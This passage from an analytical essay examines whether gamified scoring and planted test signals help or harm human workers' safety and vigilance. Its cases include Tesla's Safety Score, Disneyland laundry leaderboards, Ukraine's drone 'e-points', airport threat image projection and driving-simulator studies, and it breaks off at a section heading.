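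Tesla derived these weights from more than 26.5 billion miles of driving, which is a good reason to trust them as predictions. Hard braking probably predicts collisions because people who drive too close or look away often have to brake suddenly. A driver can avoid hard braking by leaving a bigger gap, which improves both his score and his safety, or by running a stop sign, which improves only his score.

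Tesla also shows owners a combined score that counts every mile driven with its "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" software as 100. Someone who scores 80 when driving by hand can therefore raise the combined score to 90 by letting the software drive half the miles. The driver is supposed to supervise the software during those miles, which people find hard to keep doing. The formula penalises drivers when the car forces the software to disengage, but a mildly inattentive driver may still get full marks.

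### Leaderboards in laundries and warehouses

Working in a hotel laundry is less dangerous than working on the road, but it can injure people, and a ranking can make them work faster. Lopez's *Disneyland workers answer to ‘electronic whip’* describes large screens in the basements of two Disneyland hotels in 2011. The screens listed workers by name and compared how fast they loaded items such as pillowcases into the machines. Isabel Barrera, who had worked there for eight years, called the system the "electronic whip", and the name stuck.

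Screens in Disneyland's laundry showed the slowest workers' names in red. Boing Boing's *Disneyland's laundry used "gamification" as an "electronic whip"* (2018) reports that workers said the system sped them up but caused bitter conflict. SHRM's *Be Careful* recounts that some skipped bathroom breaks to keep up, and that workers said pregnant women struggled to meet the targets. The workers' union had accepted the tracking in its 2008 contract, but the company had made it non-negotiable, so this was hardly the kind of consent that matters for games at work.

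The company could fairly reply that its hotels had tracked workers by hand for years, which was normal in the industry, as FindLaw notes. SHRM, an association of human-resources professionals, blames a design that did not suit the workers. Both points suggest that the public display caused much of the harm. Unlike a fixed target, a ranking also always puts somebody last. If everyone works 10 percent faster, the order stays the same, but everyone's wrists take more strain.

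Boing Boing reports that Disneyland laundry workers blamed the system for injuries. This is plausible, since sorting, ironing and folding carry a risk of repetitive motion injury (Canadian Centre for Occupational Health and Safety, *Hotel Laundry*). Accounts of the case are good evidence that workers felt pressured, but they give no injury rates from before and after the screens went up, so they are weak evidence of how many were hurt.

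Amazon has offered warehouse workers games in which moving real goods advances a racing car or some other figure on a screen. The company made them optional, which avoids one of the faults of the Disneyland scheme. Amazon's injury rates have drawn criticism for years, but they also reflect quotas, robots and the weight of the goods. The rates don't separate workers who played from those who didn't, so we can't use them to judge whether the games made the work more dangerous.

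In both places, the score measures output, which is easy to observe and hard to fake. Physical harm to the worker is much easier to miss, because a strain may take months to develop and a worker who wants to avoid a low score has a reason to ignore the first signs.

### Points for drone units in Ukraine

Ukrainian drone units send the government videos of their strikes and earn points for each Russian soldier they kill or incapacitate and for each weapon, vehicle or piece of equipment they destroy, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian government outlet, reported the scheme's launch in April 2025 and described it as modelled on video games. The army also ranks units each month. One battalion came first in January 2025 and sixth in May, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025).

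Unlike most points, these can be exchanged for goods. In July 2025 the Ukrainian government announced that units would soon be able to use them to get drones and other equipment from an online marketplace called Brave1 Market (Litnarovych and Frolova, *Ukraine Launches Combat E-Points System*). The exchange began in August. By 25 August units had ordered 22,000 items worth over a billion hryvnias, and deliveries took ten days on average (Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation, *Military units have ordered drones worth over UAH 1 billion*, 2025). In 2026 the scheme has delivered more than 181,000 items, and 95 percent of drone units have joined (Euromaidan Press, *Ukraine's "points-for-kills" procurement system has delivered 181,000 items to the front*, 2026).

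Supporters defend the scheme mainly as a way to supply an army. UNITED24 Media argues that the scheme gives the most effective units what they need when they need it, and that soldiers can see on the marketplace what equipment exists. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence adds, in *Over 500,000 drones ordered by the military through Brave1 Market*, that units can order directly from manufacturers without unnecessary paperwork. The defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, says the government also wanted verified data on hits, according to hi-tech.ua's *Aviation, air defense, and snipers will get E-points for enemy damage*.

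These benefits are substantial, but most of them don't depend on the game. An army could give each unit a fixed budget and let it choose its own drones from an online shop. The points add a rule for dividing the budget among units. Andrii Hrytseniuk, who heads the agency behind the scheme, told The Philadelphia Inquirer, "The more you destroy, the more you receive."

Under this rule, a unit that scores well gets more drones and can then score more. This is efficient if high scores reflect skill. But if they partly reflect where a unit is posted, some units will be short of equipment because they had few chances to earn points, even though they may need it just as much.

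The government can change what units aim for by changing which actions earn points. At first the scheme covered confirmed drone strikes. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence says it later added reconnaissance and work with ground robots, and in 2026 extended the scheme to snipers and parts of air defence. Units can also earn points for logistics and evacuation. This corrects a fault, because when only strikes earn points, a unit that uses its equipment to bring back the wounded falls behind in the ranking and gets less equipment the next month.

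Fedorov has also announced a plan to vary the points by target distance, to match the ministry's priorities for 2026. The ministry clearly expects units to follow the points, but it is harder to say how far they do. Units hit 820,000 targets in 2025, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s Defense Ministry rewards bonuses to drone units based on battlefield results* (2026). That figure has no comparison group, and soldiers at war have strong reasons to fight even without points.

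The videos make it hard to invent a hit. They are less useful for finding mistakes, because a unit has no reason to submit a video of a strike that missed or hit the wrong thing. If a kill earns points and holding fire earns none, units also have an incentive to fire in doubtful cases. Training, orders and the laws of war discourage this, and may well have a stronger influence than the points.

The competition is also open to a moral objection, because a table that lists soldiers beside vehicles may encourage people to think of the dead as points. The Philadelphia Inquirer called it "a literal first-person shooter". Defenders can reply that armies have always counted enemy losses and awarded medals, and that a country under invasion needs its best units well equipped. Both sides have a point. Evidence that the scoring made crews more careless about whom they killed would strengthen the objection,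 while the defence would be more convincing if the ministry published errors alongside hits.

### Does the score replace the aim?

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's theory of value capture describes how a score can change what people care about. Someone with rich and subtle values enters a setting that offers a simplified version of them, usually a number, and starts making decisions by the simplified version instead. *Value Capture* (2024) gives the example of two friends on holiday in Europe who refused to go to the opera because it wouldn't add enough steps to their Fitbits. Nguyen guesses that they never consciously decided that steps mattered more.

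Numbers are clearer than richer values, which makes them easier to reason with and to defend to other people. Nguyen sees a drawback: people stop working out for themselves what they value and adjusting it as they learn. According to Ohio State University's summary of his argument, they also adopt a measure that usually serves somebody else, such as an institution that needs simple figures to manage people.

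Most of the cases above have a simpler explanation than value capture. A worker who hides a sprained wrist to keep a $100 bonus still cares about his wrist, but he wants the money more. If the employer cancelled the bonus, he would probably report his next injury. The laundry workers hadn't come to value their scores for their own sake either. They called the scoreboard a whip, and they sped up because they were afraid of falling behind.

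The Tesla owners are a closer fit. Some wanted a high score only to get the software, which is an ordinary incentive. But a driver who keeps timing green lights to protect a perfect 100 after getting the software has begun to care about the score itself. Telling these motives apart requires seeing what drivers do once there is no reward left to earn, and the reports from 2021 don't follow them for long enough.

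In Ukraine, the points buy drones that units want anyway, so a soldier can pursue them without forgetting the aims of the war. The ministry keeps revising the point values as it learns what the army needs, which is the kind of adjustment people stop making once a metric has captured their values. But Nguyen's worry about handing over one's judgement still applies, because a crew that sees something the ministry has undervalued must either give up points or wait for the ministry to notice.

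Managers may be the most vulnerable to value capture, because they see the plant largely through its figures. A worker who hides an injury knows that the noticeboard's count of zero injuries is false, but his manager may believe the count, take it as proof that the plant is safe, and turn down a request for repairs.

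## Do planted threats keep screeners and controllers alert?

Airport screeners who are good at finding planted threats also tend to be good at finding real weapons, so planted threats are a useful test. It is much less certain that planted threats keep anyone alert. The main airport studies do not compare screeners who get planted threats with screeners who don't, and the one air traffic control experiment described here was too easy to show a difference.

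### Artificial signals

The idea of planting false targets predates airport screening. Watch-keeping researchers in the 1950s and 1960s knew that a radar operator could sit through a whole watch without a real target appearing, and some proposed adding false ones. Schwaninger and Wales, in *One year later*, quote the psychologist Donald Broadbent, who wrote in 1964 that people had often suggested inserting "artificial signals" among the real ones to help radar monitors and industrial inspectors. Wilkinson published an experiment on artificial signals in an inspection task the same year.

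Artificial signals give the operator more to find, so he has less reason to expect that nothing is there. They also make feedback possible, because whoever planted a false submarine knows where it was and can tell the operator at once that he missed it, which nobody can do with a real one.

### How threat image projection works

Threat image projection is the airport version of artificial signals. In an early evaluation sponsored by the US Federal Aviation Administration, Maguire and Dunn studied its use for checked baggage on a scanner that also searched for explosives automatically. Many countries now require threat image projection. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, describes how it worked for cabin bags at one international airport.

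The airport started with a library of about 1,000 X-ray images of prohibited items for each of its two types of X-ray machine. In each library, more than half the images showed bombs, and most of the rest showed guns and knives. Every item appeared from four angles, so each library held only about 250 different items. The airport replaced at least 10 percent of the images each year.

The computer added an item from the library to 2.9 percent of the X-ray images of passengers' bags, at a random position in the bag. Airports generally do this for 1 to 4 percent of bags. A screener who suspected a prohibited item pressed a button, and the system immediately showed whether the item was fictional. If it was, the screener had to examine the bag again without it, since the bag could also contain a real weapon. If it wasn't, staff searched the bag by hand or tested it for traces of explosives. A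 screener who doesn't respond in time gets a message about the miss, as Hofer and Schwaninger (2005) explain in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*.

The system recorded each planted threat as a hit or a miss under the screener's own login. European Union rules require extra training for screeners whose hit rate falls below a set level, and some airports add rewards or penalties. Screeners at this airport saw an average of 345 planted threats every six months. Threats appeared in 2.9 percent of bags, so each screener examined an average of nearly 12,000 bags in that time.

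Screeners of checked baggage often sit in another room and can't see the bags, so the system can show them a complete X-ray of a bag that doesn't exist. In the checked-baggage system that Hofer and Schwaninger studied, experts had combined each of 64 bombs with eight bags, in combinations that ranged from easy to difficult. The system also showed every bag without its bomb, so it could count false alarms as well as hits.

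The cabin version can't properly count false alarms, because it records the same entry whether a screener stops a bag with a real knife in it or a harmless one. Hofer and Schwaninger found that 333 cabin screeners raised alarms on between 0 and 19 percent of bags with no planted threat. Suppose two screeners both catch 90 percent of planted threats, but one stops 2 percent of harmless bags and the other stops 19 percent. They would get the same official score, even though the first is much better at telling threats from harmless bags, with a sensitivity (d′) of about 3.3 compared with 2.2.

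### Do the scores predict detection of real weapons?

Airports can check screeners' scores on planted threats against covert tests, in which someone tries to carry a real prohibited item through the checkpoint. Buser and colleagues compared one airport's results on 1.2 million planted threats and nearly 1,200 covert tests over four years. The screeners caught 79 percent of the items in the covert tests. Screeners whose hit rate for planted threats was one standard deviation higher had almost 50 percent higher odds of passing a covert test. For a typical screener, that would mean catching about 85 percent of the items instead of 79 percent.

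This is fairly good evidence that finding planted threats and finding real ones take much the same skill. Its main limitation is that it comes from a single airport. Buser and colleagues also cite an earlier study by Mitroff and colleagues, which found a modest correlation of 0.31 in one dataset and none in another.

Scores on planted threats overstate how well screeners detect real ones. The average hit rate for planted threats, which had risen to around 90 percent by the later years of the study, was higher than the rate in covert tests. Buser and colleagues warn that a screener who scores 90 percent on planted threats should not be expected to catch 90 percent of real ones.

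A score from a short period also depends heavily on luck, because some screeners happen to get easier images. Psychologists measure this with reliability, the share of the variation in people's scores that comes from real differences between them. Buser and colleagues recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 before a score has consequences for an individual. Reaching 0.8 took an average of 214 planted threats per screener, and reaching 0.7 took 125. As the average hit rate rose, the screeners became harder to tell apart. In the last six months of the study, a reliability of 0.9 would have taken 728 planted threats, more than any screener saw.

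The Spearman–Brown formula shows what happens with fewer images. If a score has reliability r, a score based on k times as many images has reliability

kr / [1 + (k − 1)r].

US policy requires managers to check scores every month and to send screeners who fall below a target for remedial training. If American screeners saw planted threats as often as those in the study, a monthly score would be based on about 58 of them. If a score based on 125 images has a reliability of 0.7, one based on 58 would have a reliability of about 0.52, so nearly half of the variation between screeners' monthly scores would be due to chance. That may be tolerable when the consequence is as mild as extra training, but the score would be a poor basis for a bonus or a dismissal.

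### Do planted threats improve detection?

Hofer and Schwaninger studied whether planted threats give reliable scores of how well screeners detect threats. Reliable scores don't show that planted threats improve detection, and all of the screeners worked with planted threats, so there was no comparison group. Badea and colleagues, whose air traffic experiment comes later in this section, nevertheless cite the study for the claim that planted threats lead to better detection.

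Hit rates rose over the four years that Buser and colleagues studied. Practice may have made the screeners better at finding weapons, or they may have learned to recognize the images in the library, most of which stayed the same from one year to the next. The researchers could not separate the two explanations.

The indirect evidence is stronger, since planted threats make targets less rare and so should reduce the low-prevalence effect. The feedback probably helps too. Repeatedly being told that nothing was there seems to make people reluctant to report rare targets, and screeners avoid most of this because the system gives no feedback when they correctly pass a harmless bag.

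A target in 3 percent of bags is still rare, about as rare as the cancers that volunteers sometimes missed in the study by Kunar and colleagues. Planted threats should therefore reduce the problem without removing it.

Planted threats don't seem to stop attention from fading either. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), the newsletter of a Swiss security research centre, cites a study of screeners at working checkpoints who got worse at detecting planted threats after ten minutes when the workload was high. The planted threats may have limited the decline, but they did not prevent it. The screeners in Buser and colleagues' study usually changed position about every 20 minutes, which may do more to limit such a decline.

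The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens passengers at nearly 440 airports, uses planted threats partly to keep screeners "focused and attentive", according to GAO's 2016 audit *Aviation Security*. The audit found that the TSA often did not have the results. Nearly 14 percent of airports reported no planted-threat data in the 2013 fiscal year. Some older machines could not send their data automatically, and the TSA had switched off the planted-threat system on some new machines for an extended period because of software problems.

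In 2017 the TSA told GAO that it had analysed several months of data and found planted threats to be an effective vigilance tool, though not a useful guide for designing training. The conclusion about training is reasonable, because the computer inserts the images at random. The conclusion about vigilance is harder to accept, because data on how many planted threats screeners catch can't show whether the same screeners would be less vigilant without them.

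The TSA might have got that comparison from the machines with the system switched off, if it had run good covert tests on both kinds of machine. But when a contractor repeated the local covert tests at 40 airports in 2015, screeners did worse than they had when local staff ran them. TSA officials suspected that the local tests had not stayed secret. Officials at 7 of the 10 airports GAO contacted said it was hard to find people the screeners would not recognise. One airport had been using state and local government employees and customs staff.

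The Department of Homeland Security's Inspector General ran separate covert tests in 2015, but the results are classified, according to his testimony (DHS OIG (2015)). At a U.S. House hearing, a speaker quoted his summary, which listed failures of technology and procedure as well as human error. Planted threats could have helped with only some of these failures, because even a more alert screener can't see a bomb that the scanner fails to show.

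An airport authority could run a proper experiment by varying the rate of planted threats at random between checkpoints and using covert tests to see where screeners caught more real items. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in the detection rate from 79 to 85 percent, it would need about 640 covert tests in each group, or somewhat more because the same screeners would take several tests. That is slightly more than the airport studied by Buser and colleagues ran in four years. But the TSA was running about 6,500 covert tests a year at the time of the audit, so it could have finished in a few months, provided the tests stayed secret.

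### Can screeners spot the fakes?

Some screeners say they recognise planted threats as fakes, which could let them score well without getting better at finding weapons. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger had screeners rate a representative sample of planted threats from an airport. The screeners judged that 24 percent contained visible flaws and 26 percent showed an unrealistic scenario.

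The flaws were mostly of two kinds. In some images, the planted item seemed to pass through a solid object, as when a bomb cut through the heel of a shoe. In others, the item lay at an odd angle to the objects around it, as when a bomb was tilted in a tray where the laptop, watch and belt all lay straight.

Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, then tested whether these flaws made the fakes easier to find. They mixed 600 of the images with many harmless bags and showed them to 83 professional screeners in a simulated task. Items that passed through other objects were no easier to find, perhaps because a screener has to notice the bomb before seeing that it cuts through a shoe. Items at odd angles were easier to find, by about 6.5 percentage points. About one image in six had this flaw, so removing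 it would have raised the airport's overall miss rate only from 11.7 to 12.8 percent.

Screeners don't seem to rely much on visible flaws. However, the researchers compared existing images, which differed in other ways too, instead of adding the flaws themselves. They did not test whether screeners get better at spotting flaws over the years. A study of flaws also wouldn't reveal whether a screener had memorised the image library.

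The same study points to the larger problem that many planted threats are too easy to spot. The computer often puts a bomb into a nearly empty tray, but a terrorist would probably hide it in a cluttered bag. When Riz à Porta and colleagues excluded images of simple bags and trays, the detection rate fell by about 10 percentage points. They suggest putting more planted threats into fuller bags, which would also remove most of the visible flaws. This would lower the average score, so airports that present a high score as proof of good security may not welcome the change.

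### The Delft experiment

Air traffic controllers still make most decisions themselves, but European plans call for a high level of automation by 2040. Controllers would then spend much of their time supervising software. In *Gamification in Automated Air Traffic Control* (2025), Badea, de Rooij and colleagues tested whether fictional aircraft could keep controllers engaged.

The 16 volunteers came from the aerospace faculty at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands. Most were students, and few had professional training as controllers. Each supervised a simulation based on a real sector of European airspace, in which software directed about 11 aircraft at a time. Eight people had only this traffic to watch. The other eight also had to steer fictional flights to their exits by hand, with about two on the screen at any time, while avoiding all the other aircraft. The fictional flights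 were blue and had a different shape, so they were easy to distinguish from the rest.

The software made seven errors during the 67 minutes of supervision. Four times it let an aircraft enter or come too near restricted airspace, twice it sent one out through the wrong exit, and once it let two aircraft get too close together. Badea and colleagues timed two of the errors to happen at the same moment in different parts of the screen, to look for attentional tunnelling. This is when people focus so strongly on one part of a task that they miss events elsewhere. Then the automation failed completely. The fictional flights disappeared, and everybody had to direct the remaining aircraft by hand for about 12 minutes.

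All 16 participants detected all seven errors. The experiment therefore can't show that fictional flights improve vigilance, because the group without them also caught every error. The participants knew in advance what kinds of error to expect, and errors came about every ten minutes, more often than a good automated system fails. Many said the errors themselves helped keep them vigilant.

The perfect scores do not prove that fictional flights are harmless. With eight people and seven errors, each group had 56 chances to miss an error. If those chances were independent, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 5 percent.

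The groups did differ in false alarms. Five of the eight people with fictional flights raised them, compared with one of the eight without. Many of these reports concerned close calls, such as a flight that turned late. Badea and colleagues suggest that the fictional flights made people more engaged and so more aware of borderline events. Alternatively, an hour of dealing with conflicts may have lowered people's threshold for reporting one, which could be useful where a miss is much worse than a false alarm. But the difference may also be due to chance. With groups this small, a gap at least this large in either direction would arise about 12 percent of the time even if the fictional flights had no effect.

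Badea and colleagues put more weight on how often participants clicked. People with fictional flights clicked at about the same rate before and after the automation failed, while the others clicked more after the failure. The difference was statistically significant, and Badea and colleagues interpret it as a sign of a steadier change from supervising to controlling. But the study's design explains much of it. Only the group with fictional flights had aircraft to steer during the first 67 minutes, so the two groups' clicking would be expected to follow different patterns.

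Steadier clicking did not lead to better control after the automation failed. The fictional-flight group's aircraft strayed slightly further from their ideal headings, though the difference was not significant. By median time, the two groups were equally quick to dismiss the failure message.

In questionnaires, people with fictional flights said they had to concentrate more, but also that their attention was more divided and that the information on the screen helped them less to understand the situation. Some found the fictional flights distracting. Four of the eight treated them as seriously as the other aircraft, and these four were slower to report the two aircraft that came too close together than the four who gave the fictional flights low priority. They were still about as fast as the group with no fictional flights. Fictional flights may work best for people who give them low priority,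 but comparisons between groups of four are very uncertain.

Badea and colleagues claim in their abstract that the fictional flights "reduced boredom", but their results don't support this. They report no comparison of boredom between the groups, and they write that most participants indicated a high level of boredom. The higher concentration ratings don't show that boredom fell, since a person can concentrate hard on something tedious.

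The claims about performance have become more modest over time. Badea's master's thesis, *Gamification* (2021), reported that fictional aircraft had improved supervisory performance. *Gamification for Increased Vigilance and Skill Retention*, a paper on the experiment by Badea, de Rooij and colleagues, made the same claim and added that the results supported an improvement in situation awareness (how well people understood what the traffic was doing). The 2025 paper reported no significant change in supervisory performance and no benefit to situation awareness, which fits the data better than the earlier claims.

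Fictional flights might still be useful on quiet night shifts, where Badea and colleagues now think they have the most promise. A controller watching three aircraft has more attention to spare than one watching eleven, and steering fictional flights would give him practice he might need if the automation failed. The experiment didn't test this, because its traffic was the same throughout and its participants had no professional skills to lose.

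Controllers can also be kept busy without simulated aircraft. Badea and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which regular questions about the traffic reduced the peak in workload when the automation failed but did not improve manual control afterwards. Another proposal is to automate only some of the flights and leave the rest to the controller. This is close to Bainbridge's suggestion of a period of manual control in each shift, and all of the controller's effort would go into real traffic. However, the software and the controller might follow conflicting plans.

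### Deception, stress and false reassurance

Airport screeners have no choice about working with planted threats, and they can't tell which threats are fictional until they respond. Badea and colleagues raise this as an ethical problem, drawing on a 2016 paper about gamification by Kim and Werbach. The deception is mild. The screeners in Buser and colleagues' study knew the system was monitoring them, so it misled them only about particular bags, and only for a few seconds. Most passengers would probably accept that in return for better screening. Penalties for low scores are harder to defend, especially when the scores depend so much on luck.

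Planted threats may also cause needless stress, because a screener who sees a bomb has to treat it as real. New recruits would find this most upsetting. A screener who has seen hundreds of planted bombs is unlikely to be frightened by the next one, but he may also no longer believe that any bomb on the screen is real.

The airport procedure gives some protection against this, because a screener who assumes that a bomb is fictional still has to press the button to get credit for it. The system then tells him whether the bomb was planted. But nearly every bomb he has seen on the screen was planted, so if the system reports that this one was not, he may conclude that he misread the image and the bag is safe. Buser and colleagues mention this risk and recommend frequent covert tests, which remind screeners that a threat can be real even when the system hasn't planted it. A strict rule that staff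 must search every such bag would also help, because the screener's doubts would then matter less.

Planted alarms would be harder to use in a power plant's control room. An operator who mistook a real alarm for another exercise might wait for a message confirming that it was planted, and conditions at the plant could get worse while he waited.

Badea and colleagues propose to address the ethical problems by marking the fictions clearly and letting operators switch them off. Marking removes the deception and most of the stress, and controllers who can always tell which aircraft are fictional are less likely to dismiss a real conflict as an invented one. An off switch lets them remove the fictional aircraft when traffic builds up. Controllers would need some protection from managers when they use it, because they aren't free to turn the system off if they expect to be questioned about it.

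But marking also removes much of what makes planted threats useful at airports. A controller needs no judgement to recognise a blue aircraft, so it can't make him readier to report a real fault on weak evidence. It can't measure his vigilance either. It can only give him practice and something to do, and it takes up some of his attention.

Whether the deception is acceptable depends partly on what a deceived operator might do. A screener who is fooled looks at a bag twice, but a controller who mistakes a fictional aircraft for a real one could turn a real aircraft into the path of another. Unmarked fake threats are therefore best kept to work in which the response takes little effort and is easy to undo, such as searching a bag or rereading a suspicious piece of AI-written text. In air traffic control, they are best used only in a simulator.

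### A game or a test?

Planted threats at airports count as gamification because they give screeners a hidden enemy to find, immediate feedback on whether they succeeded, and a running score. Badea and colleagues modeled their fictional flights on these planted threats.

For screeners, however, threat image projection is mostly a test. They can't opt out, their employer keeps the score, and a bad result sends them for more training. *Airport security contradictions* (Bassetti, 2018) describes how a change to the planted-threat system at security checkpoints had unplanned effects that could increase workers' resistance. Workers are more likely to resist a test than a game. The Delft fictional flights were closer to a game, or at least an exercise, because they were openly fictional and nobody kept a score that could count against participants at work.

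A game can be easy, because frequent success keeps people playing, but an easy test can't distinguish good screeners from poor ones. The images in a test should be realistic and varied, and the airport should replace them before screeners learn them. Prizes make this harder, because a screener with money at stake has more reason to memorise them. An airport could keep practice and feedback but leave scores out of pay decisions, and use covert tests to find out whether its screeners can catch a real bomb.

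## Can a game relieve boredom without drawing attention from the hazard?

A side game such as a quiz need not resemble the operator's own work, as planted bombs and fictional flights do, so it can help only by keeping the operator awake and interested. Most research on side games concerns drivers. In simulators, short spoken tasks have helped tired drivers drive more steadily and helped people supervising a partly automated car notice more hazards. But few of these experiments presented a hazard during a game, and the results of one that did are not reassuring.

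### Trivia for tired drivers

Oron-Gilad, Ronen and Shinar (2008), in *Alertness maintaining tasks (AMTs) while driving*, put 12 professional truck drivers through five sessions in a simulator. In one session they only drove, in another they also listened to music, and in each of the other three they also did a trivia quiz, a memory exercise or a test of quick reactions. Trivia kept their driving from getting worse, but only while the quiz lasted. The reaction test was the least demanding of the three tasks but left the drivers sleepier. The memory exercise tired them, and they thought it harmed their driving.

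The amount of extra work alone therefore doesn't explain the results. Trivia may have helped because it was moderately demanding, or the drivers may have found it more interesting, since most preferred it.

The timing of the extra task also seems to matter. In *A strategically timed verbal task improves performance and neurophysiological alertness*, Atchley, Chan and Gregersen analysed data from 40 students who drove a dull simulated highway for 90 minutes. The word task was to answer a spoken word with the first word that came to mind. Ten students started it only in the last tenth or so of the drive. The standard deviation of their lane position fell from 51 centimetres before the task to 38 during it, and their brain activity suggested that they had become more alert. On the same stretch, the figure was 55 centimetres for students with no task, 46 for those listening to a radio show and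 49 for those who had done the word task since the start. Atchley and Chan had found a similar benefit from a late task in 2011, on a drive of about 25 minutes. The paper also cites Gershon and colleagues (2009), who found that a trivia game improved lane keeping.

The students who did the word task from the start also took in less of the roadside. They later recalled 34 percent of the billboards they had passed, compared with 64 percent for the students with no task. The researchers call this version of the task continuous, but after about the first ten minutes it ran for only two minutes out of every ten or so.

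Students who started late also recalled 64 percent, but this is weak evidence that a well-timed task doesn't harm recall, because they did the task in only one of the nine stretches. If it had halved their recall there, their overall score would have fallen by about 4 percentage points, too little to notice in a group of ten.

Steady steering is also an imperfect sign of attention, because a driver on an empty road may hold a steadier line while paying less attention. Early in the drive, the students who were already talking kept their lane better than the silent ones, though their brain activity did not indicate greater alertness. Atchley and colleagues suggest that talking stopped them from overcorrecting. In *Hierarchical Control and Driving*, Medeiros-Ward, Cooper and Strayer (2013) added gusts of wind so that staying in lane took more attention. Under those conditions, a mental task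 made lane keeping worse.

### Questions for drivers who only supervise

In a partly automated car, the software steers and controls the speed while the driver watches for anything it might miss. In *Boring but Demanding*, Mishler and Chen showed 117 students a 45-minute video of a drive in such a car. A vehicle came the other way about every two seconds, and the students had to press the space bar when one crossed the centre line, as 68 of the 1,350 did. Some students did only this. Others also answered eight spoken yes-or-no questions during the drive, either about general knowledge (whether January is the first month of the year) or about the road (whether the speed limit was 55).

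Students who got the general-knowledge questions caught 98.0 percent of the dangerous vehicles, compared with 94.5 percent in each of the other groups. They missed an average of 1.4 vehicles, compared with 3.7 in the other groups, and false alarms did not differ significantly. Responses slowed during the drive in all three groups, so the questions did not keep people fully alert.

Questions about the road did not help. Mishler and Chen think they did make people more engaged, but that answering them took visual attention away from the traffic, which cancelled the benefit. The objects in the questions were all on the right-hand side of the road, while the danger came from the opposite lane. A quiz about the work can be less safe than one about the calendar if it draws the operator's eyes away from the hazard.

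The experiment measured the benefit of the questions but not their most obvious cost, because the researchers never asked one while a dangerous vehicle was crossing the line. We can estimate how large that cost would have to be. A side game reduces misses overall only if

(share of time spent playing) × (extra share of hazards missed while playing) < (reduction in misses from being more alert).

If each question occupied a student for ten seconds, eight questions would take up about 3 percent of the drive. Even if students had missed every hazard during those seconds, they would have missed about 4.9 percent overall, compared with 5.5 percent without questions. But a game that ran for half the drive would lose its whole benefit if it made people miss an extra 7 percent of hazards while they played.

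This fits the pattern that Mishler and Chen see in earlier research. Helpful tasks were mostly brief, infrequent and separate from the moments when people had to watch for something, while harmful ones tended to run continuously, load memory and overlap with the watching. In Drory (1985), for example, truck drivers in a long simulated drive did better when they periodically read out the odometer.

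It is also a reason to doubt that the quiz worked as a game. Confirming that January comes first is not much fun, and the students had no score to beat. The questions may have worked only as interruptions, like the plain alarm in the earlier experiment on missed targets. The students also saw a hazard about every 40 seconds, so the benefit may not be the same size on real roads.

### Turning the driving into a game

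A designer can make a game of the driving itself instead of adding a separate quiz. Steinberger, Schroeter and Watling, in *From Road Distraction to Safe Driving*, tested a phone app called CoastMaster on 32 men aged 18 to 25, a group especially prone to risky driving. The phone was mounted on the windscreen of a driving simulator. The app's background was blue below the speed limit, purple at the limit and red above it. As the driver approached a lower limit, the app challenged him to coast down to it without touching the pedals, and awarded up to three stars.

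Each man drove for about 16 minutes with the app and 16 without it. With the app, they spent 28 percent of the time speeding instead of 34 percent, and when they sped, they exceeded the limit by less. They also slowed down earlier for new limits. They rated the drive with the app slightly less boring, but the difference was not statistically significant.

At the end of the last drive, a pedestrian stepped out from behind a school bus while the men using the app were in a coasting challenge. These men took 3.11 seconds on average to slow almost to a stop, compared with 2.57 seconds for the others. The difference could be due to chance, since each man met the pedestrian only once. If it is real and the delay came before braking, a car at 45 kilometres an hour would travel nearly 7 metres further.

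The delay deserves serious attention. Among the 17 men whose glances were recorded, the challenges drew an average of 16 short glances at the phone and about two lasting two seconds or more. At 60 kilometres an hour, a car travels 33 metres in two seconds. Steinberger and colleagues also suggest that the men may have hesitated to brake because the game had trained them to avoid the pedals. Tesla's original Safety Score had a similar fault. A better display could reduce the glances, but the scoring would still need an exception for emergencies.

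A longer experiment found larger benefits, but again drivers did not respond better to a sudden hazard. Bier, Emele and colleagues, in *Preventing the risks of monotony related fatigue while driving through gamification*, had 31 people drive a simulated German motorway three times, for about two and a half hours each: once alone, once with a talkative passenger and once with a game. The game ran for about five minutes in every fifteen. It awarded points for keeping the lane, the speed or the distance to the car ahead, then asked questions about the surroundings. The best player would win a €50 voucher. Near the end of every drive, a wild boar ran into the road 120 metres ahead.

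| Result | Alone | With passenger | With game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents, all drivers together | 18 | 4 | 4 |
| Times out of lane, per driver | 55 | 39 | 43 |
| Out-of-place road signs recognised afterwards, out of 3 | 2.4 | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| Time to react to the boar | 1.9 s | 1.8 s | 2.0 s |
| Drives in which the car hit the boar | 30% | 30% | 37% |

The fall in accidents, defined as running into the ditch or the central barrier, is striking but uncertain. It depends heavily on a few drivers and falls short of the usual level of statistical significance. The published averages and standard deviations imply that one driver had all four accidents with the game, and that at least one driver had five or more when driving alone. The improvement in staying in lane is more certain, though the game sometimes awarded points for staying in lane.

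The game also helped people notice more of the misplaced signs, which is better evidence of attention to the road than steady steering. But neither the game nor the passenger detectably changed how people responded to the boar. Everyone took about two seconds to react, while an attentive driver needs about 1.2 to 1.4. Bier and colleagues think this test may have come too late in the drive to be informative. Still, it is the test most like an operator's job, which is to respond to something unexpected after hours without incident.

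### When a game holds too much attention

The qualities that make a game good at relieving boredom also make it hard to stop playing. A player who is one move from a record has a reason to finish the move before looking up. Attentional tunnelling may also make the player miss events elsewhere, even in plain view.

People concentrating on one thing can also fail to notice sounds, including alarms. Dehais and colleagues, who have studied pilots, call this "inattentional deafness". An operator absorbed in a game may therefore miss an alarm that would rouse a bored one. This also limits what we can conclude from the trivia experiments. A spoken quiz suits drivers because it leaves their eyes free, and most hazards on the road are visible. In a control room that relies on audible alarms, the quiz would compete with the signals the operator needs to hear.

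An operator who does notice the alarm still has to work out which readings changed and what colleagues said while he was playing before he can act sensibly. Mishler and Chen describe a study by Miller and colleagues (2015) in which people in an automated car were less likely to get drowsy if they read or watched videos than if they only supervised the car. But they had 20 seconds' notice before they had to take over, and drivers get much less notice of a pedestrian or a wild boar. Keeping drivers awake is therefore only part of preparing them to take over.

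### The Bad Aibling collision

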